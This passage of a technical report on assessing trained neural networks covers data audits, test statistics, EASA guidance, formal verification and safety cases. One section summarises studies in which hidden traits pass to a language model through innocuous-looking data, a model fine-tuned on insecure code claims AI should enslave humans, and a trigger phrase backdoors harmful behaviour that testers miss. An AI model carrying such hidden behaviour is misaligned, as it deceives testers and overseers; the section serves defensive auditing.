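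Developers then clean the data, and they should justify every deletion. If low sun damages some images, deleting those images removes low sun from the training data. Fischer points out that developers who delete examples assume that the cause of a missing value is unrelated to the data. In his guidelines, he tells developers to keep incomplete examples and estimate the missing values, although he accepts elsewhere that deletion can be adequate when only a few examples are affected. EASA allows either method if developers then check that the data still meet the requirements.

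Next, the developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set, which they keep out of training and use to estimate performance on new cases. Fischer suggests putting half the data in the training set and a quarter in each of the others. For fewer than 100 examples, he recommends cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. For safety-related systems, EASA wants the test set to share no examples with the other two.

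Keeping test images out of the training set is not enough for video, because successive images hardly differ. If the developers assign two thirds of the images to training at random, a test image has an eight in nine chance that the image just before or just after it is in the training set. The detector has then been trained on nearly the same images it is tested on. Assigning whole journeys or whole streets to one set avoids the problem. If the test score falls sharply when the developers do this, the earlier score partly reflected memorization.

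### Are the data representative?

Representative data contain the same variety of cases as the intended use, in the same proportions. EASA treats the variety separately and calls it completeness. To check completeness, developers can divide each operating condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. For the shuttle, the bands for lighting, weather, distance and concealment gave 72 combinations. A collection of 36,000 images would average 500 per combination, but might include only four of distant, half-hidden pedestrians on a wet evening.

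The count covers only listed conditions, and nobody can list every background a pedestrian might stand against. EASA therefore also suggests reducing each example to two or three numbers that capture most of the variation, then plotting them to look for gaps. It admits that reliable information about how often situations occur in service is hard to get, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. The definition of the operating domain, against which completeness is judged, is also uncertain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, notes that the method depends on this definition but that developers have no further guidance on it, and proposes a way to write one.

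For data such as engine measurements, Fischer recommends modelling the density, meaning how thickly the examples lie in each region of the inputs. His preferred model adds together several bell-shaped curves:

p(x) = Σⱼ P(j) p(x|j)

Here p(x|j) is the jth curve and P(j) is its share of the total. If the density is low at high speed and heavy load, there are few examples to train the network on under those conditions. The developers can then collect more data, discard some examples from the dense regions, or keep the data and widen the error bars where examples are scarce. Once the network is in service, the same density model can also detect inputs unlike any in the training data.

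Fischer, however, wants training examples spread evenly over the inputs, with equal numbers in each class rather than a representative mix, because a network trained on one tumour image for every 99 healthy ones will hardly learn to recognise tumours. This is reasonable for training if the developers correct the network's probabilities afterwards, but the test results still have to reflect the real proportions.

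The correction is easy to get wrong. The method in Fischer's own appendix is to divide each output by the real-world probability of its class, but Bayes' theorem requires multiplying by it. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of images with and without tumours gives a 50% probability of a tumour, and 1% of real images show one. Dividing raises this to 99%, when it should fall to 1%. An assessor should recalculate a few cases by hand.

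### Noise, and inputs with two right answers

The engine controller's developers assumed, without checking, that their measurement noise followed a normal distribution. Fischer explains how to test this. The developers can plot the residuals, the differences between the network's predictions and the recorded targets, against the values a normal distribution would produce. If the points lie on a straight line, the assumption fits.

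Fischer tried this on a sine wave with added noise. He trained a network on 100 points between 0.1 and 0.4, and its residuals lay on the line, although a histogram of them did not look normal. When he tested the network between 0 and 0.7, it had to extrapolate, and the points at the upper end no longer lay on the line. A network that had not trained for long enough clearly failed.

He also tested whether the average residual was zero. The test statistic was −0.23 for the well-trained network, −1.51 for the extrapolating one and −2.74 for the undertrained one. Only the last fails at the usual 5% level, so an assessor relying on this test would have passed a network that was working outside its training data over much of the range. The plot is the better check. The engine controller's developers should draw it separately for light and heavy loads, because the noise may differ between them.

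A different fault arises when one input has several valid outputs. Fischer's example is a robot arm that has to find the joint angles that put its hand in a given place. Suppose both segments are one metre long. The upper segment can point at 30° with the forearm turned a further 60°, or it can point at 90° with the forearm turned back 60°. Both positions put the hand in the same place, 1.73 metres from the shoulder. A network trained on both to minimise the sum of squared errors learns their average, an upper segment at 60° with no bend at the elbow, so the hand overshoots by 27 centimetres. Similarly, a shuttle that learned steering from drivers who passed a parked van, some on the left and some on the right, might steer straight at it.

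A larger network or a different training algorithm will not help, because the error function itself produces the average. Fischer had no dependable way to detect the problem from the data alone when there were more than a few variables. Under his guidelines, developers who suspect it should train a network that predicts a distribution with several peaks instead of a single value.

If the arm needs only one answer, the developers can first train a network in the easy direction, from joint angles to hand position, and freeze it. They then train a second network to choose angles for which the first network predicts the requested hand position. The second network learns only one of the two poses.

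### Repeating the training

An assessor needs a rerun of the training with the same seeds, code and data to check that the records are complete. If the result is different, something is missing from them. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and cause tiny differences, so the developers should state beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. The assessor also needs reruns with different seeds to see how much the result depended on chance.

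Fischer asked how many such runs an assessor needs and how to compare them, but gave no number. He suggested using a committee, a group of networks whose predictions the software averages. If the networks' errors were unrelated, a committee of ten would cut the average squared error to a tenth. In practice the gain is much smaller, because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

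His guidelines also require developers to report the performance of every model they considered, including the ones they rejected. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and compares them on validation images showing 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors were independent, the best detector would, by chance, miss only about 8.2% of the pedestrians. An assessor who saw only that result would mistake it for an improvement. Results on the test set can correct this mistake, but EASA warns that developers who change the data or settings after a disappointing test may need a new test set.

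To compare two trained detectors on the same test images, Fischer recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which exactly one of them is wrong. If one detector alone is wrong on 50 images and the other alone on 30, the statistic is

(|50 − 30| − 1)² / (50 + 30) = 4.5

If the detectors were equally good, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so the difference is probably real. But this compares only one run of each, and Fischer points out that it does not measure how a different training set would affect the results. He proposes instead training each method ten times, on different halves of the data.

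### How much of the road-vehicle standard still works

These checks add to the ordinary ones, some of which no longer work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed every software process requirement in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard lists 83 software methods and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the integrity level. The counts below come from adding up their 16 categories by purpose.

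| Purpose | Methods | Share still usable without a specification | Share still usable if people cannot interpret the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice in design and coding | 32 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Verification | 15 | 50% | 26% |
| Testing | 26 | 52% | 97% |
| Fault tolerance | 10 | Not scored | Not scored |

The percentages are weighted shares. Salay and Czarnecki counted each highly recommended method twice and averaged the results over four integrity levels. Each column assumes that only one thing is missing. The shuttle's detector has neither a full specification nor interpretable weights, so at most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing would remain.

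Inspections and walkthroughs fail when nobody can interpret the model, because they depend on people reading the implementation. Static analysis and formal verification also become less useful, because somebody has to understand the implementation to interpret their results. Testing is barely affected by this, but without a specification a tester often cannot work out the right answer. Fault tolerance is the easiest to apply to trained systems, because it protects the vehicle from a faulty component whatever the cause. The eight coding guidelines can still apply to the program that does the training, but not to the weights it produces.

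To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications and new requirements for data sets, model selection and training. They also add a decision point before a team commits to machine learning. They argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it contains a limited number of cases and may not represent the rest, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many. They also argue that training does not count as verification, because the procedure is designed to produce a model that fits the examples.

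### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has designed a process around the data, called learning assurance, which replaces checks on written code with planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. Developers of conventional software usually follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. In the first half, developers prepare the data, train the network and verify it with the test set. In the second half, they convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again with the same test set. The requirements at the start and the tests of the complete system at the end remain conventional.

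Fifteen of EASA's objectives concern the learning process. The applicant must record the settings and training curves, give evidence that training is reproducible, and analyse how the result changes with the random starting weights or with small changes to the data. The guidance does not cover systems that keep learning in service, and EASA will not accept them at this stage.

One objective calls for a limit on the generalisation gap, G, which is the difference between the error rate in development and the rate in service. The limit takes the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ, so the gap stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

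G < √{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

N is the number of training examples, and d measures the complexity of the family of models. If d is one million, a limit of one percentage point would require about 124 billion examples. EASA concedes that the limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. It lets applicants derive a limit from a large test set instead, and that limit does not depend on the model's complexity. So for now, meeting this objective about the learning process means testing the product.

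None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, although it may refer to the paper when setting conditions for a particular project. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and opened a three-month consultation. EASA says the proposal provides detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

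Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. In June, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the person in charge may be somewhere else or not present at all. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

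An assessor can therefore use EASA's objectives as a checklist but cannot yet cite them as general rules. The AMLAS method and the draft aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 both call for similar records.

### Is training like compiling?

The Aston guidelines compared training software to a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. The comparison holds for the training program itself, which an assessor can check like any other code. EASA likewise asks applicants to state how far they rely on the training environment and to qualify it accordingly.

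A compiler, however, preserves a meaning that is already written down. The source code of the engine interlock determines when the fuel valve must close. If the compiled program closes the valve under any other conditions, an engineer can show that the compiler is wrong by comparing the program with the source. Two correct compilers may produce different instructions, but both programs will close the valve under the same conditions.

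Training has no such text to preserve. The labels specify what the detector should answer for the training images, and the training program looks for weights that produce those answers. The detector's answer for any other image depends on which weights the program happens to find. Two training runs can therefore produce detectors that give different answers for an image of a child on a scooter, even if neither run contains a programming error.

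Training is as repeatable as compiling if the data, training program and seed are fixed and the hardware behaves the same each time. Those three inputs could therefore be called the trained system's source code, but nobody can read them and work out what the detector ought to do about the scooter. The only way to find out what it will do is to run it, so there is nothing independent to compare the result with. Repeatability helps an assessor identify the network and investigate its faults, but it doesn't show that the network works well.

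The comparison with compiling works much better after training. Developers often have to shrink the network or convert it to another format before it will run on the aircraft's computer. The new version should preserve the trained network's behavior, as a compiled program should preserve the meaning of its source code. EASA asks applicants to verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they established earlier. An assessor can give both versions the same inputs and compare their outputs, much as an assessor of a compiler would.

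### The same process with different results

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much models can differ when they are trained with the same data and code. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, each time giving the already trained model further training in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which affected the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

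The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary validation examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on examples in which the subject and object change places, such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, which it does not. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An assessor who had checked only the training process and the ordinary validation score would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

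D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different seeds. Average accuracy was 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and about 20% on coarsely pixelated images, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. They found similar effects in medical imaging and in models that predict illness from patient records.

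The two studies show that a sound process and a good average score do not establish how a network will behave in situations the held-out data hardly cover. An assessor approves one particular set of weights, so the failures of the 49 other copies don't matter if the delivered network passes the right tests. But the studies also show that retraining is riskier than it looks. The shuttle company might add a few hundred images, follow the same procedure and get a detector with the same overall score that is worse at detecting half-hidden children. The developers need to repeat the tests on difficult cases after every retraining, and it would be sensible to choose those cases from the hazard analysis before anybody sees the results.

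The models were fairly small by current standards, and both papers tested them in situations that differed from the ordinary test data. More varied training data may well reduce the spread, but the developers would still have to measure it, because the ordinary score did not reveal it in either study.

### Data that look harmless

The audit described so far works only if an inspector can recognise bad data by looking at it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

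A harmful trait was also passed on this way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher whose earlier training had made it give malicious answers, and filtered numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, out of the data. The student still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. Neither human inspection nor automatic classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If both start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will generally move them closer. They also produced the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, which learned to classify more than half of them correctly without training on any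 digit images. The assessor of a detector might meet the same situation if the developers used one network to generate or label data for another. A record of which model produced the data and how that model had been trained would then be useful, because the assessor may find nothing by reading the data.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. An inspector could recognise these data as faulty. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a set of questions the researchers had selected, so the figure does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary conversation. The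 original model gave no such answers to those questions.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly harmful. An auditor who checked only the answers would have found the same flaws in both data sets and could not have predicted which one would make a model broadly harmful.

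In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model, but an auditor with access to the training data could have noticed that the same odd phrase appeared with every piece of insecure code.

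## Testing the trained model

After auditing the data and the training, the assessor still has to find out how the delivered network behaves. Most of the evidence comes from the held-out test set. The testers run the network on all N examples in the set, count the wrong answers, e, and report e/N. This fraction estimates the network's average error rate on new cases drawn in the same way as the test set.

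### What 7,200 samples can show

The developers of Questar, the sleep monitor, compared it with manual classifications on 7,200 samples. If it had got every one right and the samples were independent, the rule for failure-free tests would put its error rate below 3/7,200, or about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. This is a hypothetical best case, and a perfect score is hardly possible when clinicians often disagree with each other.

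Samples from one night's sleep are not independent, and Nabney and colleagues do not state how many recordings these came from. Suppose there were 50, with 144 samples from each. A cautious assessor would judge whole recordings and call a recording a failure if it contained any wrong answer. Fifty recordings without a failure give an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

on the share of recordings that contain an error. The percentage is much higher because the assessor now has 50 independent cases instead of 7,200. It also measures something different, and a clinician who has to diagnose patients may care more about recordings than about seconds.

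An assessor who still wants a limit for single samples can estimate how many independent samples the data are worth:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of samples in each recording, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same recording, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each recording is always entirely right or entirely wrong. If ρ is only 0.1, the 7,200 samples provide as much information as about 470 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.04% to about 0.6%.

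The same problem affects results that contain errors. Suppose Questar disagreed with the clinician on 10% of the samples. Treating the samples as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.7 percentage points. If the disagreement rate varied between the 50 recordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin would be ±2.8 points. The assessor can calculate this wider margin from the results for each recording, so the developers should report those as well as the total.

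An average can also hide poor results on rare cases. Paven writes that Questar's developers wanted to detect micro-arousals, awakenings of a few seconds that the old 30-second steps missed. If micro-arousals made up 1% of the test set, there would be 72 of them. Even if the model made no errors on these cases and they were completely independent, the upper limit on its error rate for micro-arousals would be 4.1%, about 100 times the limit for the whole set.

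### Using the same test set again

Paven wants developers to leave the test data untouched until the testing stage. He also wants testers to run the remaining tests after finding a failure, so that the developers know exactly which requirements the network misses and which stage of the work to return to. Both rules are sensible, but the second gives the developers results from the whole test set. Once they change the network in response, those examples no longer represent unseen cases.

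Suppose the developers submit 20 versions, each with an error rate just above the 0.04% limit. Each has a 5% chance of getting through the 7,200 samples without an error. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through. The testers could bring the overall risk back to 5% by requiring 99.75% confidence for each version, which doubles the limit to about 0.08%.

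This correction works if an independent tester holds the data, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops after the first pass. Until then, the developers learn only that every earlier version failed. If they can see which samples the network got wrong, the correction is no longer enough, because they could add those samples to the training data. The next version might then pass while making as many mistakes as before on other samples.

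### When the conditions change

The limit also assumes that future cases resemble those in the test set. Suppose 1% of Questar's recordings in service come from a type of recorder that the testers never used. They know nothing about the error rate on that type, so they have to allow for the worst:

0.99 × 0.04% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.04%

One unfamiliar recording in 100 has weakened the limit by a factor of 25. Engineers may have good reason to think the new recorder will work, but that reason has to come from their knowledge of the recorders, because the test provides no evidence about the new one.

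A set of traffic-sign classifiers shows the effect. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for networks trained on German signs. The researchers who trained these networks also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the kinds of sign that Germany also has.

| Network's input image | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
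|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% correct | 88.17% correct | 81.50% correct |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% correct | 87.78% correct | 83.90% correct |

The first network's error rate rose from about 3.6% in Germany to 18.5% in China. The networks' ranking also changed, so anyone who chose a network for China by its German score would have picked the worse one.

If the test set contains all the conditions found in service but in the wrong proportions, Paven suggests correcting for this by weighting each example according to how common such cases are in service compared with the test set. If dusk accounts for 5% of the test images and 20% of the journeys, each dusk image counts four times. But a few heavily weighted images can dominate the result, and weighting can't make up for a condition that the test set lacks.

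Paven applies the same reasoning to copies of a network. Before installing one somewhere else, the developers should check that the new surroundings match the old ones, and retrain and retest the network if they are in doubt. For a network that forecasts measurements over time, he adds a check for errors that grow over the test period. A harder test is to feed the network's own predictions back in as inputs, because its errors then accumulate.

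### A failure rate from error bars

So far, the testers have only counted right and wrong answers. For a network that predicts a continuous quantity, the Aston theses propose calculating the failure rate from the network's own error bars. Paven devised the method because he could not find an existing one.

For the engine that is in danger above 2,000 revolutions a minute, that speed is the failure boundary, and the calculation has four steps.

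1. For each input x, the network gives a prediction and a standard deviation. Together they define a bell-shaped distribution p(t | x) of the values t that the speed could really have. The error bar extends two standard deviations either side of the prediction.
2. If the error bar reaches the boundary, the system raises an alarm.
3. If the whole error bar lies below the boundary, the developers calculate the chance that the true speed is nevertheless above it.
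4. They average these chances over inputs that occur as often as they would in service.

In symbols, with b for the boundary,

P(undetected failure) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(t > b | xᵢ)

where the developers enter zero for every input that raises an alarm. The invented figures below assume a standard deviation of 40 revolutions a minute throughout.

| Predicted speed | Share of readings | Top of error bar | Chance that the true speed exceeds 2,000 undetected | Undetected failures per million readings |
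|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 90% | 1,880 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
| 1,880 | 4% | 1,960 | 0.135% | 54 |
| 1,900 | 1% | 1,980 | 0.62% | 62 |
| 1,950 | 5% | 2,030 | 0, because the alarm sounds | 0 |

The total is about 116 per million readings, or one in 8,600. To convert this to an hourly rate, the developers would need to know how often the system takes a reading and whether errors tend to persist from one reading to the next.

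The calculation needs no recorded target values, as Paven points out, so the developers can generate as many inputs as they like from a model of how often each occurs. Fischer recommends Monte Carlo integration, which averages over randomly chosen points and works with many input variables. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of points. More points make the result more precise, but they cannot help detect wrong error bars, because nobody compares the new predictions with a measurement.

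The result therefore depends on the shape of the distribution far from the prediction, where there are few data. Suppose 98% of the errors have a standard deviation of 40, but the other 2% have one of 120, perhaps because a sensor occasionally sticks. The error bars then contain 94.5% of the true values instead of 95.4%, so the network would still pass Paven's check that they contain about 95%. But the undetected failures rise to about 1,140 per million readings, almost ten times the original figure. Most of them occur at a predicted speed of 1,800, where the first calculation found practically none.

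Fischer compares four ways of obtaining the error bars. The first trains another network to predict the original network's error from the input and its distance to the nearest training example, which requires storing the entire training set. The second trains another network to predict the size of the squared error. The third is Bayesian training, which uses many plausible sets of weights instead of one and produces error bars as part of its result. The fourth calculates how noise in the inputs spreads to the output. All four assume good training data, and Fischer knew of none that covered every source of error. He argued that missing, noisy or contradictory data would no longer cause uncertainty if developers dealt with them first. That is too optimistic, because the true value of a missing item is still unknown after it has been estimated.

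The developers also have to check that the error bars are narrow enough. Paven suggests making small random changes to each known input, about half the size of the average gap to its neighbours, and measuring the bars at the new inputs. He prefers this to choosing inputs by how common they are, because the bars tend to be widest where data are scarce, and that method would seldom select inputs there.

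Fischer concluded that the resulting failure rate was "better founded than the estimates associated with traditional software". An assessor can inspect every assumption behind the rate and recalculate it with a different one. But neither thesis compares a calculated rate with observed failures, and Fischer left a trial on an industrial system for later. Questar's error bars did not generalise to new data, which is a reason to demand that comparison. Until the developers have made it, an assessor should treat the calculated rate as a prediction that a large enough test could refute.

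### Why coverage carries over badly

In a conventional program, structural coverage shows which parts of the code the tests never reached. A network runs nearly the same lines of code for every image, with different numbers. One photograph of an empty street could give complete statement coverage of the shuttle's detector without testing whether it recognises a pedestrian. Coverage remains useful for the ordinary code around the network, such as the part that crops the image.

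*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron here is a node in the network, and a test covers it by raising its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

In experiments with ten randomly chosen test inputs, neuron coverage seemed a much better measure than line coverage of how thorough the tests were. Neuron coverage varied across three networks, with the 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits activating 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

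Other researchers devised finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one from a system called DeepGauge. It divides the range of values each neuron takes in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates a version of MC/DC, the strictest measure in the aviation rules for written code.

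The basic weakness of the comparison with code is that a neuron, like a single weight, usually has no requirement of its own. An inactive neuron therefore does not point to a particular gap in the tests, and activating it does not show that the network's answer is right. There are also far too many combinations of active neurons to cover. A network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, though many of them may never occur.

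In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether generating inputs to increase neuron coverage improved tests, and found that it made them worse. *D-Score* (2023) summarises the evidence that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. A tester rewarded for activating neurons can do so with strange images that no camera would record.

Other studies mostly agree. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different subsets of test inputs with the number of faults each subset found, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that tests generated to increase coverage were less effective than gradient-based tests,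 which use the network's mathematics to find small input changes that cause an error. However, retraining the network on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had found. Coverage-based tests may therefore find some additional faults, but an assessor should not accept a high coverage percentage as evidence that the testing was thorough.

### Tests without a correct answer

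Labelling is slow, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by comparing the network's answers on related inputs. For example, a pedestrian detector should find the same number of pedestrians in an image and its mirror image, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct number.

The relation has to be true of the task. Mirroring an image works for pedestrians but not for traffic signs, because "turn left" becomes "turn right". For a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last, a tester could require that signs of heavier wear never increase the predicted life. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for tools that prove properties of neural networks, includes a requirement of this type from Collins Aerospace for networks that make this prediction.

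If the two answers break the relation, at least one of them must be wrong. If 4% of pairs break it, the average error rate over all the images, original and altered, is therefore at least 2%. But a safety argument needs an upper limit on the error rate, and metamorphic testing cannot supply one, because a detector that never reports anybody gives consistent answers for every pair of mirror images.

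Testers can also give the same input to several networks trained for the same task and examine the cases where the outputs differ, as *DeepXplore* did. This finds mistakes that only some of the networks make. If all of them learned from the same faulty labels, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the comparison will miss it.

### What a formal proof covers

Any test, with or without labels, covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs by proving mathematically that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined set.

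A tiny network shows how the tools work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Suppose the developers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative or zero, the first neuron is 0, and if x is positive, the second neuron is 0. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

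This method is called branch and bound. The best tools calculate much tighter bounds and use graphics processors, but each split can double the number of cases, so large networks may take too long to check.

In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP. The main track had 24 groups of problems, compared with 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each problem specifies a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

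The score covers only problems that the competition chose, so it does not mean that anyone can verify 94% of useful networks. One well-studied group of problems uses networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have only 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. Another group uses vision transformers, a modern type of image network. Its organisers deliberately shrank these to about 70,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems included some in which only a single pixel could change.

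The permitted changes can also be physically very small. One group of problems concerns a camera that moves around a room, and in one example the movement covered is a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind is exact, but the shuttle's camera will shake much more than that.

Proofs are most useful where engineers can write down the conditions a system must meet. Another group of problems involves checking safety conditions for controllers in every state within fixed limits. These systems have two to six state variables, so a proof can cover the whole range in which the controller is meant to work, which no test set could do.

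An assessor also has to check whether the verification tool is right. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they notice the mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include some problems with known answers, and hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

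The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. Assessors who looked only at the development process might have distrusted it. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track and does not appear on the list of incorrect results. This is good evidence about the product, though the competition cannot expose every false proof.

### Robust but wrong

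Many of the properties in the competition are about local robustness to small changes in the input. Ladner and colleagues report the figures below for image classifiers trained specifically to make this robustness provable. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. The size of the change is given as a fraction of the full brightness range, and any or all of the pixels can change.

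| Image set and network | Permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No result within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The first network gave the wrong answer for about 16% of the unaltered images. A proof of robustness for one of those images would show only that the network gives the same wrong answer when the image is slightly altered. The testers need a correct label for the unaltered image before they can count a proof as evidence of a correct answer.

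The third network had to withstand changes four times as large, and it classified only 57% of the images correctly. Developers of a detector may face a similar choice between resisting small changes and recognising more pedestrians. Requiring robustness to ever larger changes eventually becomes a mistake, because a large enough change turns one object into another, and the answer should then change too.

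The proofs also apply only to the neighbourhoods of the images that the testers chose. For a new picture, the 66% in the first row is again an estimate from a sample of 10,000, with a margin of error of about one percentage point if the images are independent. The tool could in principle check each new picture, but it sometimes needs more than 1,000 seconds, and there would be no label to show whether the stable answer was right. NNV, another tool in the competition, has a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

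### Do statistical claims suit a safety case?

Nabney and colleagues expected statistical claims about neural networks to suit safety cases, and added that developers can express many of their assumptions as numbers and test them before the system enters service. This view has some merit, because the developers of a trained network have to collect realistic inputs with correct answers anyway, whereas those of a conventional program may have to create them specially for statistical testing.

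The form of the claim does not make it easier to support. In the Questar example, 7,200 independent samples without an error would support a limit of one failure in 2,400, which falls within the range for SIL 3 if taken as the probability of failure on one demand. The 50 recordings would support a limit of one in 17, which falls within the range for SIL 1. Both calculations use the same network and the same answers, and differ only in what the assessor counts as an independent case.

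The advantage is greatest for modest targets, such as the shuttle's limit of one missed pedestrian in 500 encounters. For a limit of one in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, and the labels would have to be more accurate than the detector. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, even a perfect detector would appear to fail about 30 times, and somebody would have to recheck each image to discover that the label was wrong.

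## Combining the evidence, deciding and reassessing

The assessor of the shuttle's pedestrian detector now has an audit of the data and training, and a report on the finished network's test results. Suppose both are favourable. Somebody still has to explain why they support the claim that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 500 encounters, decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and settle what happens to the approval when the detector or the town changes.

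### Writing the argument down

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for writing a safety case for a trained component, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for practitioners. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. Habli, one of the method's developers, had criticised standards in 2010 for leaving the step from process to failure rate unstated.

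AMLAS has six stages, and in each one the developers fill in a template for that part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developers must justify | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the trained component | Find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| Requirements | Targets for the model that capture those requirements | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
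| Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Only signs found on British roads |
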